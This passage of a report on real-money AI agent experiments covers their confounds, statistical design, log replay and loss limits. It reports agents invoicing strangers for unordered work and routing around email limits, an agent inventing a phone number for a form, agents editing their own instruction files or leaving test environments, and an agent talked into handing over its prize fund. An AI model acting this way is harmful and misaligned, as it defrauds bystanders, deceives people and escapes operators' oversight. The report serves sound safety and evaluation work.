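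The wording of the goal may explain much of the misconduct in business experiments. Bottleneck Labs told its agents to make as much money as they could, starting immediately, and two of them sent strangers invoices for work nobody had ordered. The company did not run the same agents with a milder goal, or with the same goal and pretend money. In simulations by Ling and colleagues, a performance target was enough to make models break rules with no real money involved. The prompt is therefore at least as plausible a cause of the invoices as the $300 in each agent's account. The same doubt applies to any experiment whose prompt combines an extreme goal with a short deadline.

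Telling an agent that its money is real also changes the wording, and may make it more suspicious that it is being tested.

### What the operator earns

DX Terminal Pro charged a 2% protocol fee on every swap, or about $400,000 on about $20 million of trading. Whoever received the fee earned more when the agents traded more, whether or not the users made a profit. Fortune (2025) quotes an analyst making this point about Donald Trump's memecoin, whose creators also collect trading fees and so need to care only about steady volume.

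Barton and colleagues, who work for the laboratory, don't say who received the protocol fee. All of it may have gone to DXRG, or some may have paid for rewards or running costs, so DXRG could have earned at most $400,000 from it. The market's contracts are public, so anyone willing to take the time could trace the payments.

Together, the users withdrew 395 ether less than they had deposited. The $400,000 fee was about 208 ether at OpenSea's price from before the launch, so it could account for roughly half of the shortfall.

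An operator that earns money from trading also has a reason to regard a cautious agent as broken. Before the launch, DXRG rewrote its prompt because many agents were refusing to trade because of fees. The change was defensible, since the agents had been weighing the fee before they looked at the market. But a laboratory with no income from trades might have accepted more of that caution.

The play-money market also took in real money. Its entry NFTs cost 0.0125 ether each, so buyers spent about 458 ether if they paid that price for all 36,647. People in the "pretend" condition had already spent real money, which would make any comparison with the later experiment less clear.

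Agent-run businesses can have a similar second income. Galaxy, a crypto investment firm, describes companies without human staff that issue tokens carrying no formal ownership rights, while the projects behind them earn a share of the trading fees. Such a company can report revenue without selling anything to a customer, so reports on these companies should separate sales from token income.

### Publicity

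Freysa's developers seem to have kept little of the fees. According to interview answers given in Freysa's name, which the developers relayed to The Block, 15% was reserved for future games, or about $8,000 of the first game's fees. Plisio reports that Eternis AI, the company behind Freysa, disclosed $30 million in funding the following May. The games were only one part of its business, but the attention they drew may well have been worth more than the fees.

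A company that wants attention has a reason to build an agent that somebody will eventually beat. Starlog describes Freysa's security as apparently weak on purpose, and according to the project's documentation, safety researchers routinely break prompts like the one it used. An agent that a bank had designed carefully would therefore be harder to rob than Freysa's defeat suggests.

Publicity can also distort how an operator describes an experiment in progress, so measurements from the finished run are a better guide than announcements made to attract users. While DX Terminal Pro was running, DXRG called it possibly the "most insane" experiment of its kind and offered journalists interviews with participants about their strategies or their panic. It predicted that the agents would generate up to one trillion tokens (units of text). Barton and colleagues later counted about 70 billion.

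### Help behind the scenes

An operator can let an agent go bankrupt in a simulation, but when real money is at risk, people step in before a mistake becomes expensive. Andon Labs cancelled its shopkeeping agents' worst orders, and Bottleneck Labs shut down the agents that were sending invoices. These interventions protected people, but because of them, the final accounts understate what the agents would have lost on their own.

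Both companies reported those interventions. Readers can't see the ones that operators leave out, though a sudden recovery, a gap in the logs or an unexplained change of version may hint at them. Barton and colleagues write that DX Terminal Pro's final harness ran unchanged for all 21 days, yet their appendix includes a "final-day" template for informing agents that the tournament is in its last stage. The two may be compatible, since the template could insert some text automatically, but they don't explain when that wording first appeared.

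Participants can also affect the results by intervening. A DX Terminal Pro user could pause the agent, withdraw unspent ether or order an emergency sale. The vault's final balance therefore reflects the user's actions as well as the model's decisions, and users with their own money at risk had more reason to panic and step in. Logs that record whether the user or the agent made each change would separate the two.

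### Why the published runs are unusual

Suppose an agent does something newsworthy in 5% of runs, and twenty operators each run it once. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them sees it happen. If only that operator writes an article, readers learn about only that run and may assume the agent usually behaves that way.

Real-stakes experiments are especially prone to selective publication because they are expensive to repeat and make better stories. An invented invoice is more newsworthy when an agent sends it to a real stranger than when it appears in a simulation. The published record therefore probably exaggerates how often agents misbehave with real money. Press coverage is also selective. Most accounts of Freysa concentrate on the first game and give little space to later contests such as Encyclopedia Galactica, which attracted 145 participants and had a pool of $6,842.

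Researchers also select which events to report from within a run. The POOPCOIN sell-off was the largest of several thousand sell cascades in DX Terminal Pro. Barton and colleagues report the total number of cascades, so readers can see that this example is extreme.

The best protection against selective reporting is a plan published before the results are known. Belotti and colleagues preregistered their plan and reported that promising models money made no difference. An operator who wanted a dramatic finding might not have published that result. Without a published plan, readers can at least check how many runs the operator started and whether the operator describes the uneventful ones.

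### What random assignment can remove

A researcher can recruit people first and then randomly assign them real or pretend money. The two groups will then have similar wealth, skill and appetite for gambling, apart from chance differences. But some of the factors above are consequences of real stakes, so random assignment doesn't remove them from the measured difference. People with money at risk may use better software, copy more carefully or open more accounts, and an operator may watch their agents more closely.

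Whether software use matters depends on the question. A bank that wants to know how its agent will fare against thieves should count the thieves' software as part of the threat, but a researcher who wants to know whether money makes people think harder has to measure software use separately.

| Factor | Effect of random assignment | What the researcher still has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth, skill, willingness to gamble | Balances them among the people recruited | How recruits differ from people who would choose to pay |
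| Prompt and harness | Removes the problem if both groups use the same ones | Any change during the run |
| Rising fee | Helps only if the fee no longer depends on earlier attempts | What each person had read before trying |
| Token rewards and consolation payouts | Removes the problem if both groups get the same offer | Whether people acted for the side reward |
| Several accounts and collusion | Does not prevent them | Links between accounts |
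| Use of language models | Balances access but not use | Which models each person used, and for what |
| Operator's help | Does not prevent it | Every intervention, in both groups |
| Operator's income and choice of runs | No effect | Who receives each fee, and how many runs took place |

The choice to pay is the hardest of these to deal with. Everyone in a randomised study has to accept the possibility of using real money, so people who would refuse are missing from both groups. Outside the study, only people willing to pay take part, and this selection is part of the effect of real stakes. If the researcher removes it, the result will be less confounded but may describe different people from those a deployed agent will face.

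Random assignment also works badly when the two groups can watch each other. If players with pretend money copy the strategies of players with real money, the groups will behave more alike, and the experiment will underestimate the effect of the stakes.

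## How can a study isolate the effect of stakes, and how should its results be judged?

Comparing real money with pretend money is expensive because the operator has to honour the outcomes in the real-money group. In Project Deal, where 69 employees let agents trade their belongings, Anthropic ran four markets but honoured the trades from only one.

Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for that person's agent and used the same instructions in all four markets, which ran at the same time on Slack. Nobody could step in once trading began. The agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees could watch two of the markets, but they didn't learn which market was real until they had filled in a survey about the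 results of all four.

### One real market out of four

An employee who named a careless price in the interview might have had to sell a bicycle for it, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The same answers also shaped the three unpaid markets. Anthropic couldn't have honoured the trades in all four markets, because each item could be handed over only once.

Economists do something similar when they ask people to make many choices and pay for one at random, as Holt and Laury did with their lotteries. Paying for every choice can change what people choose when goods belong together, like the pair of shoes in Azrieli, Chambers and Healy's *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* (2019). Suppose someone chooses between a left shoe and an apple, then between a right shoe and a banana. If the experimenter pays for both choices, a person who prefers fruit to a single shoe may still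 choose both shoes to get the pair. If only one choice counts, they will pick the fruit, which is the preference the experimenter wanted to learn.

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) proved in *Incentives in Experiments* that paying for one randomly chosen problem is essentially the only scheme that always makes honest choices the best ones. They assume only that people like any change that improves the result of one possible draw and leaves the others unchanged. In their 2019 paper, they note that the theory doesn't allow for mistakes, so it doesn't cover effort. Someone whose choice has a one-in-ten chance of counting has less reason to think hard about it. Project Deal avoided this problem because each person gave one interview, which was certain to count in the real market.

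Nobody in Project Deal faced a market they knew was unpaid, so the experiment can't show how real stakes changed anyone's behaviour. To find out, Anthropic could have told a random half of the employees before the interview that no goods would change hands, and compared the prices the two halves named. Shoppers tend to overstate what they would pay, so the half expecting no exchange would probably have offered more for other people's belongings.

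### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic used the extra markets to compare two models instead. In the real market and one unpaid market, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The p-values below give the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

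| Measure | Advantage of Opus over Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when each model sold it once (44 items) | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price received as a seller, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
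| Owner's satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so these price gaps are large. In an extreme case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People hardly seemed to notice the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. In a group this small, at least 20 people would have had to prefer the same model's results for the usual statistical test to rule out chance, so this is weak evidence that people didn't notice the difference.

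Haiku traded only in markets whose deals Anthropic didn't honour, so no employee lost money because of a weak agent. Employees also filled in the survey before anyone had exchanged anything, and someone who had just handed over a bike for $38 might have felt differently about the sale.

The price gap would probably also shrink if everyone upgraded. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers, which suggests that some of Opus's advantage came from bargaining against Haiku. Anthropic warns that Opus may have found better opportunities, in which case the estimates could overstate its bargaining advantage.

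Project Deal also shows why random assignment is useful. Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own bargaining instructions. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, though they had also asked for much higher prices in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices, the gap fell to about $1 and could easily have been due to chance.

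### Eight versions of one game

To isolate the effect of stakes, a study has to separate three things that usually change together. The prize fund can be real or imaginary, participants can pay for each attempt or play for free, and the operator can tell the agent that its money is real or say nothing about it. Crossing these options gives eight versions of the game. Belotti and colleagues used a smaller design of this kind, crossing a promise of pay with an instruction to act as a human.

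Suppose researchers recruit people to attack an agent guarding a prize fund of $1,000, and give everyone $100 to keep or spend. They randomly assign each person to one of the eight versions. Each person can send up to ten messages, which cost $5 each in the paying versions and nothing in the free ones. The fee and the prize stay fixed, so they can't rise together as they did in Freysa's game. Everyone faces the same model and harness, and the agent's memory starts empty for each person.

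| Comparison, with the other two factors held fixed | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Real or imaginary prize fund | How the chance of a real prize changes the participants' messages |
| Paid or free messages | How a fee changes the number and quality of attempts |
| Agent told or not told that the money is real | How the statement changes the agent's decisions |

Researchers can also check whether the fee has a different effect when the prize is real. People who pay for messages may write better ones only if they can win something.

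Comparing real and imaginary funds measures an effect on people, because the agent reads the same text about its money in both cases. Researchers can test this by sending the same messages to an agent with each kind of wallet. If its behaviour differs by more than chance, the harness probably reveals which wallet is real, perhaps through an address that belongs to a test network.

The effect of telling the agent about the money is harder to isolate. When Mikaelson and colleagues replaced abstract gambles with realistic decisions, such as which variety of crop to plant, the added detail changed the task as well as its realism. Similarly, a sentence about real money may make an agent careful just by mentioning losses. The agents that aren't told about the money should therefore read a neutral sentence of about the same length. Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether a model makes the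 same choice when the wording changes but the payoffs don't, so researchers should try several versions of both sentences. They also need to measure whether the agent believed what it read.

In two of the eight versions, the operator falsely tells the agent that imaginary money is real. Even if lying to a model is harmless in itself, it may give future agents a reason to doubt true claims of real money. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that these agents may come across published descriptions of earlier tests.

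Participants need to know whether they can win real money, unless they have agreed in advance that the operator may mislead them. Taking fees from people who wrongly think there is a prize would be fraud. But if participants know there is no prize, they are being asked to pay to attack an empty wallet. Few would do so for long, and those who did would be playing for fun. The $100 gift at the start also weakens the comparison, because people may treat it more casually than their own savings.

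Researchers can avoid lying by telling some agents that their wallet has a 90% chance of holding real money and others that it has a 10% chance, then assigning real money at those odds. They can then compare the two groups. The groups' beliefs will differ less than if one were told the money was real and the other that it was fake, and the unusual statement of odds may suggest to agents that they are in an experiment. The same method works in human experiments with prizes.

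### One win in 482 attempts

Even a well-designed contest may produce too few wins to be informative. The Block reports that Freysa's players won on attempt 482, which suggests a success rate of about 0.21% per attempt, but with a single win the plausible range around that figure is very wide.

Suppose that every attempt independently had the same chance p of success. The chance of 481 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁸¹, which is 2.5% when p is 0.76%, so a higher success rate would make such a long wait surprising. The chance of at least one success in 482 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁸², which is 2.5% when p is about 0.005%. These two values of p form a 95% confidence interval whose upper end is about 145 times its lower end.

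The assumptions are also wrong, because the messages were not equally serious and, according to ForkLog, earlier ones influenced Freysa's replies. So the uncertainty is greater than calculated, and Freysa may not have had a single success rate.

The win still shows that someone could beat the agent. Kapoor and colleagues similarly say that one success by an agent can show that a task is feasible without providing much evidence about a typical attempt.

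### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose that researchers want to know whether a change in the stakes cuts attackers' success rate from 1% to 0.5%. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and they use the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. If attempts are independent, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

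where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives about 4,700 attempts per group. At Freysa's average fee of about $110, each group that pays would spend over $500,000, so a comparison of two paying groups would cost participants more than $1 million. The two groups together would also win about 70 times, so the operator would have to keep refilling the prize fund.

Larger differences take far fewer attempts to detect. By the same formula, detecting the gap in Gray Swan's contest between Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) would take only about 100 attempts per model, though the formula is rough when successes are so few. Researchers with a small budget can therefore compare models, but they probably can't measure a modest effect of money on a rare failure.

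### Counting people as well as messages

The calculation treats 4,700 messages as 4,700 separate pieces of evidence. But messages from the same person, which statisticians call a cluster, have similar results because skilled attackers tend to keep succeeding and poor ones tend to keep failing. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

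If each person makes m attempts and the correlation between any two of that person's attempts is r, the required number of attempts grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the researchers would need almost 8,900 attempts per group, from nearly 890 people.

The problem also affects ordinary benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the fact that many questions shared a passage tripled the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value. The test was therefore about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

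Anthropic allowed for clustering by person in its main estimates for Project Deal. But deals in one market also affect each other, since an agent that buys a bike leaves one fewer for the others. Only two markets mixed the models, which is too few to estimate how much such results vary between markets. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem in *SimVerity*, a study of agents that control smart-home devices. Repeating a trial many times in one home doesn't show how the agent would perform in other homes.

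Researchers can get more precise estimates from a small sample by comparing results on the same items. Anthropic compared the prices of the same 44 items under both models, so price differences between items, such as a ruby and a plush dog, didn't add noise. In an example from Miller, two models' scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, and comparing them question by question cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

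### How long a trading contest would have to last

Profit is an even noisier measure than success in a contest. Suppose an agent's yearly return has a standard deviation of 60 percentage points. If daily returns are independent and equally volatile, the standard error of a 21-day return is 60 × √(21/365), or about 14 percentage points. A real edge of 20% a year would add only about 1.2 points on average over those 21 days.

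After t years, the edge adds up to 20t points and the standard error is 60√t. The total reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold, when t = (1.96 × 60/20)², or about 35 years. The researchers would then have only about a 50% chance of detecting the edge. An 80% chance would take about 71 years, and the agent's edge would have to last the whole time.

Running more agents helps only to a limited extent, because they all depend on the same market. If the returns of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, using 100 agents instead of one only halves the wait. Subtracting the return on a similar unmanaged portfolio from the agent's return is more effective. If the remaining difference has a volatility of 20%, the wait falls from 35 years to about four, which is still far longer than any of the contests.

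DX Terminal Pro's tokens were much more volatile. If their daily standard deviation was 10%, the low end of the price moves described as typical in its prompt, the standard error over 21 days is about 46 percentage points. Trading studies this short can show more about how an agent makes decisions, such as whether it follows its instructions or invents rules, than about whether it can make money.

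### When to stop and what to decide in advance

When a contest ends at the first win, dividing one by the number of attempts overstates the success rate on average. Suppose the true rate is 0.2% and many operators each run a contest until someone wins. Their estimates would average about 1.2%, six times the true rate, because early losses produce very high estimates, such as 33% for an agent that loses on the third message. The reason a contest stopped also affects the upper limit on the success rate. Freysa's contest ended at the first win, after 482 messages, which gives an upper limit of 0.76%. If its developers had decided beforehand to accept exactly 482 messages, one win would have given an upper limit of 1.15%.

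An operator who can stop an experiment at any time can stop it when the results look best. DeepSeek would have looked far more skilled if Alpha Arena had ended at the model's mid-season peak. The operator should publish an end date, or a rule such as "stop after 5,000 attempts", before the experiment starts. A loss cap may force an early stop, but the operator can say in advance how the analysis will treat it.

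The plan should also name the main comparison. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI could use old ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming nothing would change. The results didn't support it, although the forecasts were better for 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour. Because they had registered the hypothesis first, readers can see that the main test failed. They also disclose that they updated their forecasting method after the model's release, but before looking at the results they were trying to predict.

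Researchers also benefit from deciding in advance what will make a trial invalid. Zhan and colleagues used cameras to check whether a smart light had really switched off, after first testing that each camera could distinguish on from off. When one camera's exposure drifted, they excluded the session from their evidence but kept it in their records. The equivalent in an experiment with money is deciding how to count an order that staff cancel. If the question is what the agent would have done alone, the order should count as a failure even though nobody lost anything.

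### Complete logs and a frozen harness

A final balance doesn't show whether an agent traded well, got lucky or had help. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should record everything the agent received, each step it took, what it produced and how they graded it. For a study of stakes, the record has to include the exact words about money, and what each participant knew and paid.

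In an experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded if judged by the outcome alone, but the logs showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one, and that people had stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues blamed the agent for only one of these interventions, when it lost track of its login details, and attributed the others to Apple's rules or a software crash. They published the logs, so readers can judge the cause of each intervention for themselves.

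The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting costs and doing trial runs to find faults in the harness before the main experiment.

After those trials, the harness should stay fixed, because small technical differences can matter. In DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues kept even the sampling settings and hardware the same. In Zhan and colleagues' study, one agent's runs matched the planned scenario only 52% to 88% of the time. This rose to 100% after they changed the model and the software that served it, but they had changed several things at once and couldn't tell which one made the difference.

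If an operator finds a dangerous fault during an experiment, fixing it is more important than keeping the harness unchanged. The operator can then treat what follows as a new experiment.

### Replaying live episodes

With good logs from a real-stakes experiment, researchers can rerun its important decisions without risking more money. They rebuild what the agent saw just before a decision, connect the agent to a fake wallet and let it decide again. If the agent behaves much as it did in the live run, they can change one thing, such as a sentence saying that the money is real, and compare the results.

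Williams and colleagues tested a simpler version on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But it also made some large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2.

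Replays also look less like tests than standard evaluations do. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from standard evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replays. This strongly favors building simulations from live records instead of inventing them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a related method, LURE, which replays an agent's real work and adds the test question at the end.

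Agents with tools are harder to replay, because a tool's response may depend on a bank balance or a website that has since changed. Letting the agent use the live system would risk the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. At first, a model asked to pick out the real record chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator could consult the original record, the code, past tool responses and read-only services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

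Replaying Freysa's messages would deal with some of the problems in estimating its success rate. Researchers could send each of the 482 messages to fresh copies of the agent, so that earlier messages couldn't affect the result. They could do this both with and without a statement that the money was real. Repeating each message a few times would help, but further repeats would soon add little. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question four times halves the variance, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeating messages also doesn't add new players to the sample. Miller advises against reducing the randomness of the model's answers to get steadier results, since this can change its behaviour.

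The main limitation of replay is that the recorded people can't react to the agent's new answers, so an attacker's next message may no longer make sense. Replay can measure how a statement about money affects the agent, but measuring how money affects attackers requires live participants.

A replay can also share the faults of the simulator behind it. Zhan and colleagues ran the same smart-home scenarios in a simulator and in a real home. The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but cameras in the real home showed 42 failures in which a light hadn't yet changed when the agent checked it. A second simulator gave the same results as the first on every case they shared. The equivalent fault with money would be a simulated wallet that confirms every payment immediately. An operator could find such faults by running some of the same episodes with small real sums.

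Nubank, a digital bank, combines the two in its customer service. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the bank first tests new agents in a simulation, where tools that would change a customer's account return imitation responses. It then evaluates the agents that pass with real customers and uses those results to decide on deployment.

### Questions to ask of a published study

These questions can help a reader judge almost any real-stakes experiment. The answers are for DX Terminal Pro, one of the better documented examples.

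| Question | DX Terminal Pro |
|---|---|
| Which comparison supports the main claim? | Different prompts on the same saved situations before launch. The live run had no pretend-money group. |
| Who knew that the money was real? | The users did. The published prompt excerpts don't tell the agent. |
| How many independent observations are there? | Far fewer than 3,505, because all the vaults shared one model and one market. |
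| Did the researchers publish their analysis plan first? | The paper mentions no such plan. |
| Did the model and harness stay the same? | Yes, for all 21 days, according to the researchers. |
| Can outsiders check the records? | Partly. Trades, settings and strategies are public, but many measurements come from internal logs. |

The paper is fairly convincing about prompts, because in tests such as moving the sentence about fees, the researchers changed nothing else. It is much less convincing about which users made money. Barton and colleagues mention that owners who avoided the chat were the most often profitable of the active groups they looked at, but when researchers compare many groups, the one that stands out often does so partly by luck.

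The paper includes no comparison that isolates the effect of real money. Six users of the laboratory's later system traded with both real and imaginary money. An easy first step would be to compare the instructions that each of them gave in the two cases, although six people are too few to settle much.

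## How should losses and harm be bounded?

The seven agents that Bottleneck Labs tested held $2,100 in total and spent about $360, but two of them billed strangers for $12,431. A loss cap limits only what an agent can pay, so it did not limit these invoices. The cap also excluded the cost of running the models, which was higher than the cap.

### Four separate limits

An operator has to limit the agent's money, its permissions, the people it can reach and the commitments it can impose on others. An agent with no money can still send thousands of emails, and restricting its contacts to one person doesn't prevent it from giving that person everything it has.

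An agent's permissions are the actions its tools let it take, such as buying stock, issuing refunds or changing its own settings. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested had no restrictions on their tools and could edit the files that held their operating instructions, so they could remove any rule written there.

An agent's reach is everyone it can affect, whether by email, through a website or in a market. Its commitments include invoices, job offers, promised refunds and contracts, all of which can cost people money even when none leaves the agent's account. An operator can often restrict these commitments without closing the business. For example, Quinn, the agent responsible for nearly all of Bottleneck's invoices, could have sold its code reviews through payment links, which charge only the people who choose to use them.

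### Adding up the exposure

Exposure is the most that people could lose before someone stops the agent. For the operator, it is the account balance plus the running costs. For participants, it is whatever they have deposited or can spend on fees. For strangers, a rough upper limit is

new contacts per hour × hours until someone stops the agent × largest commitment per contact

Quinn's largest invoice was for $599. If an agent could send 20 invoices of that size an hour and its operator checked on it every twelve hours, it could bill strangers for $143,760 before anyone noticed. If it could contact only five new people a day and charge each of them at most $50, it could bill them for no more than $250 in that time.

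The operator should plan for the maximum loss and set aside enough money to cover it, because an operator can't know in advance how many people will pay, and an unexpected bill takes up people's time and worries them even if they ignore it. Most people would not pay. If just one of Quinn's 50 invoices had brought in the average amount, strangers would have lost $247.

### Limits on the account

The simplest limit is a small account that the operator uses only for the experiment. *Agentic wallet contracts*, the TON blockchain's documentation for agent wallets, advises owners to deposit only what they are willing to risk. Each agent should have its own account, because one agent's mistake could otherwise use up the others' money. Automatic top-ups would allow losses to exceed the initial deposit.

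The operator can also let the agent trade but not withdraw funds. This prevents an attacker from persuading the agent to send them money. But the attacker could still buy an obscure token, persuade the agent to buy enough of it to raise the price, and then sell.

Limits on trade size and price make this trick less profitable. A size limit caps each trade, and a price limit cancels a trade if the agent would get a much worse price than the one it saw. Software outside the model has to enforce both limits, because an attacker may persuade the model to ignore a rule in its prompt, or the model may misread the rule.

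If the agent makes payments, the operator can restrict them to a list of approved recipients. In Uchibeke's replays of attacks on a simulated bank, this kind of check stopped every forbidden payment.

### Limits on speed, and who can stop the agent

A rate limit restricts how often the agent can act. It has to cover every channel at once, because both of Bottleneck's invoicing agents switched to invoices after reaching their email limit. An operator can prevent this by sending all outgoing messages and payments through one gateway that counts them together.

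The operator can require a person to approve large transactions, which is how Andon Labs avoided selling MacBooks for $5. The threshold should apply to the day's total as well as to each payment, or an agent with a $50 threshold could make twenty $49 purchases without approval. Reviewers also need enough time to read the requests. This would be difficult if they had to approve every action by DX Terminal Pro's agents, which took roughly ten a minute, day and night.

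Someone must also be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. TON's dashboard shows an agent's transactions as they happen and lets the owner remove the agent's key, which ends its access to the wallet. Such a control is useful only if a named person is watching and knows when to use it. In Quinn's case, strangers did the monitoring in practice, and Bottleneck stopped the agent after they wrote in to complain about its emails.

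A good plan lists the events that will stop the run, such as a complaint from someone outside the experiment, a payment to an unknown account or a 20% loss in one day. It also names someone to deal with unfinished orders and open trades.

Refunds can repair some of the harm. Blockchain payments are irreversible, so the operator has to pay refunds from a reserve. But if the operator promises to refund every loss, participants no longer have anything at stake. A reasonable rule is to refund all losses to bystanders and any participant losses caused by faults in the harness, such as a duplicate order, but not participant losses from ordinary bad trades.

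### Network access

Agents from several AI companies left their test environments in 2026 and got into outside systems, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. An experiment with real money should therefore block all network traffic by default and open only the connections the task needs, such as one exchange and one payment service. The operator should test the block from inside the agent's machine before the run. Telling the agent that it is offline is not enough, as Anthropic's incidents showed.

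Isolating agents doesn't prevent all harm either. Shapira and colleagues kept their agents off personal computers and let owners grant access to one service at a time, such as read-only access to a calendar. This protected whatever was outside the agent's machine, but not the email account that one agent, Ash, reset.

An agent that has to find customers needs web access, and with an ordinary browser it can reach almost anyone. The operator can limit the agent to a list of sites or have a person review everything it posts.

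### The vaults in DX Terminal Pro

DX Terminal Pro combined many of these limits. Barton and colleagues report that it banned withdrawals and kept the agent's key from changing the user's settings or strategies, transferring ownership or calling other contracts. The model could only buy, sell or record an observation, so it had no way to contact anyone.

Users set a maximum trade size, from 5% to 100%, and a maximum slippage, from 0.1% to 50%. Slippage is the gap between the price the agent expects and the price it gets. Software outside the model enforced both limits. Each purchase of a newly launched token had a further limit, which started at 0.01 ether, rose by 0.01 ether every five minutes and ended after 50 minutes. Users could stop the agent with a pause button or an emergency sale.

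These controls made theft difficult but still allowed large trading losses. With the maximum trade size at 5% of the available ether, an agent that bought at every call could have spent 46% of its ether in twelve calls, or about an hour. With the maximum at 100%, an agent could have lost half its money to fees even if prices never moved. Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling cost 1 − 0.977², or about 4.5%. Losing half the money would have taken 15 such round trips, or 30 calls, over two to two and a half hours.

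The prompt discouraged this behaviour with waiting times and a rule against pointless round trips, but these were instructions to the model. Barton and colleagues describe no limit on a vault's total loss. The software could, for example, have paused an agent once its vault had lost 30% and asked the user whether to continue. The median vault lost about half of its user's money, so most vaults would have reached this limit. The pauses would have protected some users, but the researchers would have learned less about how agents trade after a large loss.

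### What each limit costs

| Limit | Cost in realism | Behaviour it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Small account | Attackers and customers have less to gain | Caution or recklessness that appears only with large sums |
| No withdrawals | A thief has to use an indirect method | Handing over the money, as Freysa did |
| Size and price limits | The agent can't make its worst trades | Reckless bets |
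| Approved recipients | A shop can't pay a new supplier | Paying an impostor |
| Rate limits | The agent works more slowly than it could | Spamming, or rushing into a token |
| Human approval | A person corrects the agent's mistakes | Large bad purchases |
| Stop control | The run ends when something goes wrong | Whatever the agent would have done next |
| Refunds | People take more risks if they expect their money back | Careful behaviour by customers and investors |

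An operator can often block an action and still study it, because the harness can record the attempted action before the check stops it. In a contest like Freysa's, the operator could count an attempted transfer as a win and pay the attacker a fixed prize from another account. The attacker would still earn real money, and the operator could never lose more than the prize.

This works less well if the experiment continues afterwards, because the agent will see that the payment failed. The harness could report a false success instead, but from then on the agent would be in a simulation.

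### What participants are owed

Participants should know before they pay what the agent can do with their money, how much they could lose, who receives the fees and how they can leave. Barton and colleagues write that users knew the event was experimental and that real capital was at risk. But anyone who took DXRG's "never completely out" slogan literally may have underestimated the risk.

A ceiling on personal losses should be a sum of money. DX Terminal Pro's trade limits were percentages, which don't protect someone who deposits their savings. The ceiling should also apply to each person rather than each wallet, since one person can own several wallets. Enforcing it would probably require identity checks, which would put off some crypto users. A low ceiling would also limit what the study could show. Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious as real prizes grew, so a study with a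 $200 ceiling can't show how people would instruct an agent that managed $20,000.

Contests with entry fees may attract people with a gambling problem. Freysa's growing jackpot and possible payout to the last sender both gave losing players a reason to continue. Researchers can screen applicants with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-question test on which a score of 8 or more out of 27 indicates problem gambling. Applicants may not answer honestly, so it also helps to discourage compulsive play with a fixed fee, a daily limit on attempts and no countdown.

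Publishing an experiment's logs lets others check the results but reduces participants' privacy. Barton and colleagues say that DX Terminal Pro's participants entered on the understanding that their settings and strategies would be public. But records on a public blockchain are hard to delete, so participants who change their minds can't withdraw their data. A written strategy may reveal something about its author's finances, and anyone who connects the wallet to a name can trace all of it to that person.

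An operator can store the strategies privately and put only a hash of each one, a short code calculated from its text, on the blockchain. If the operator later shows the text to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The operator can also publish the logs without personal details and let researchers apply to see the rest.

### Deceiving participants

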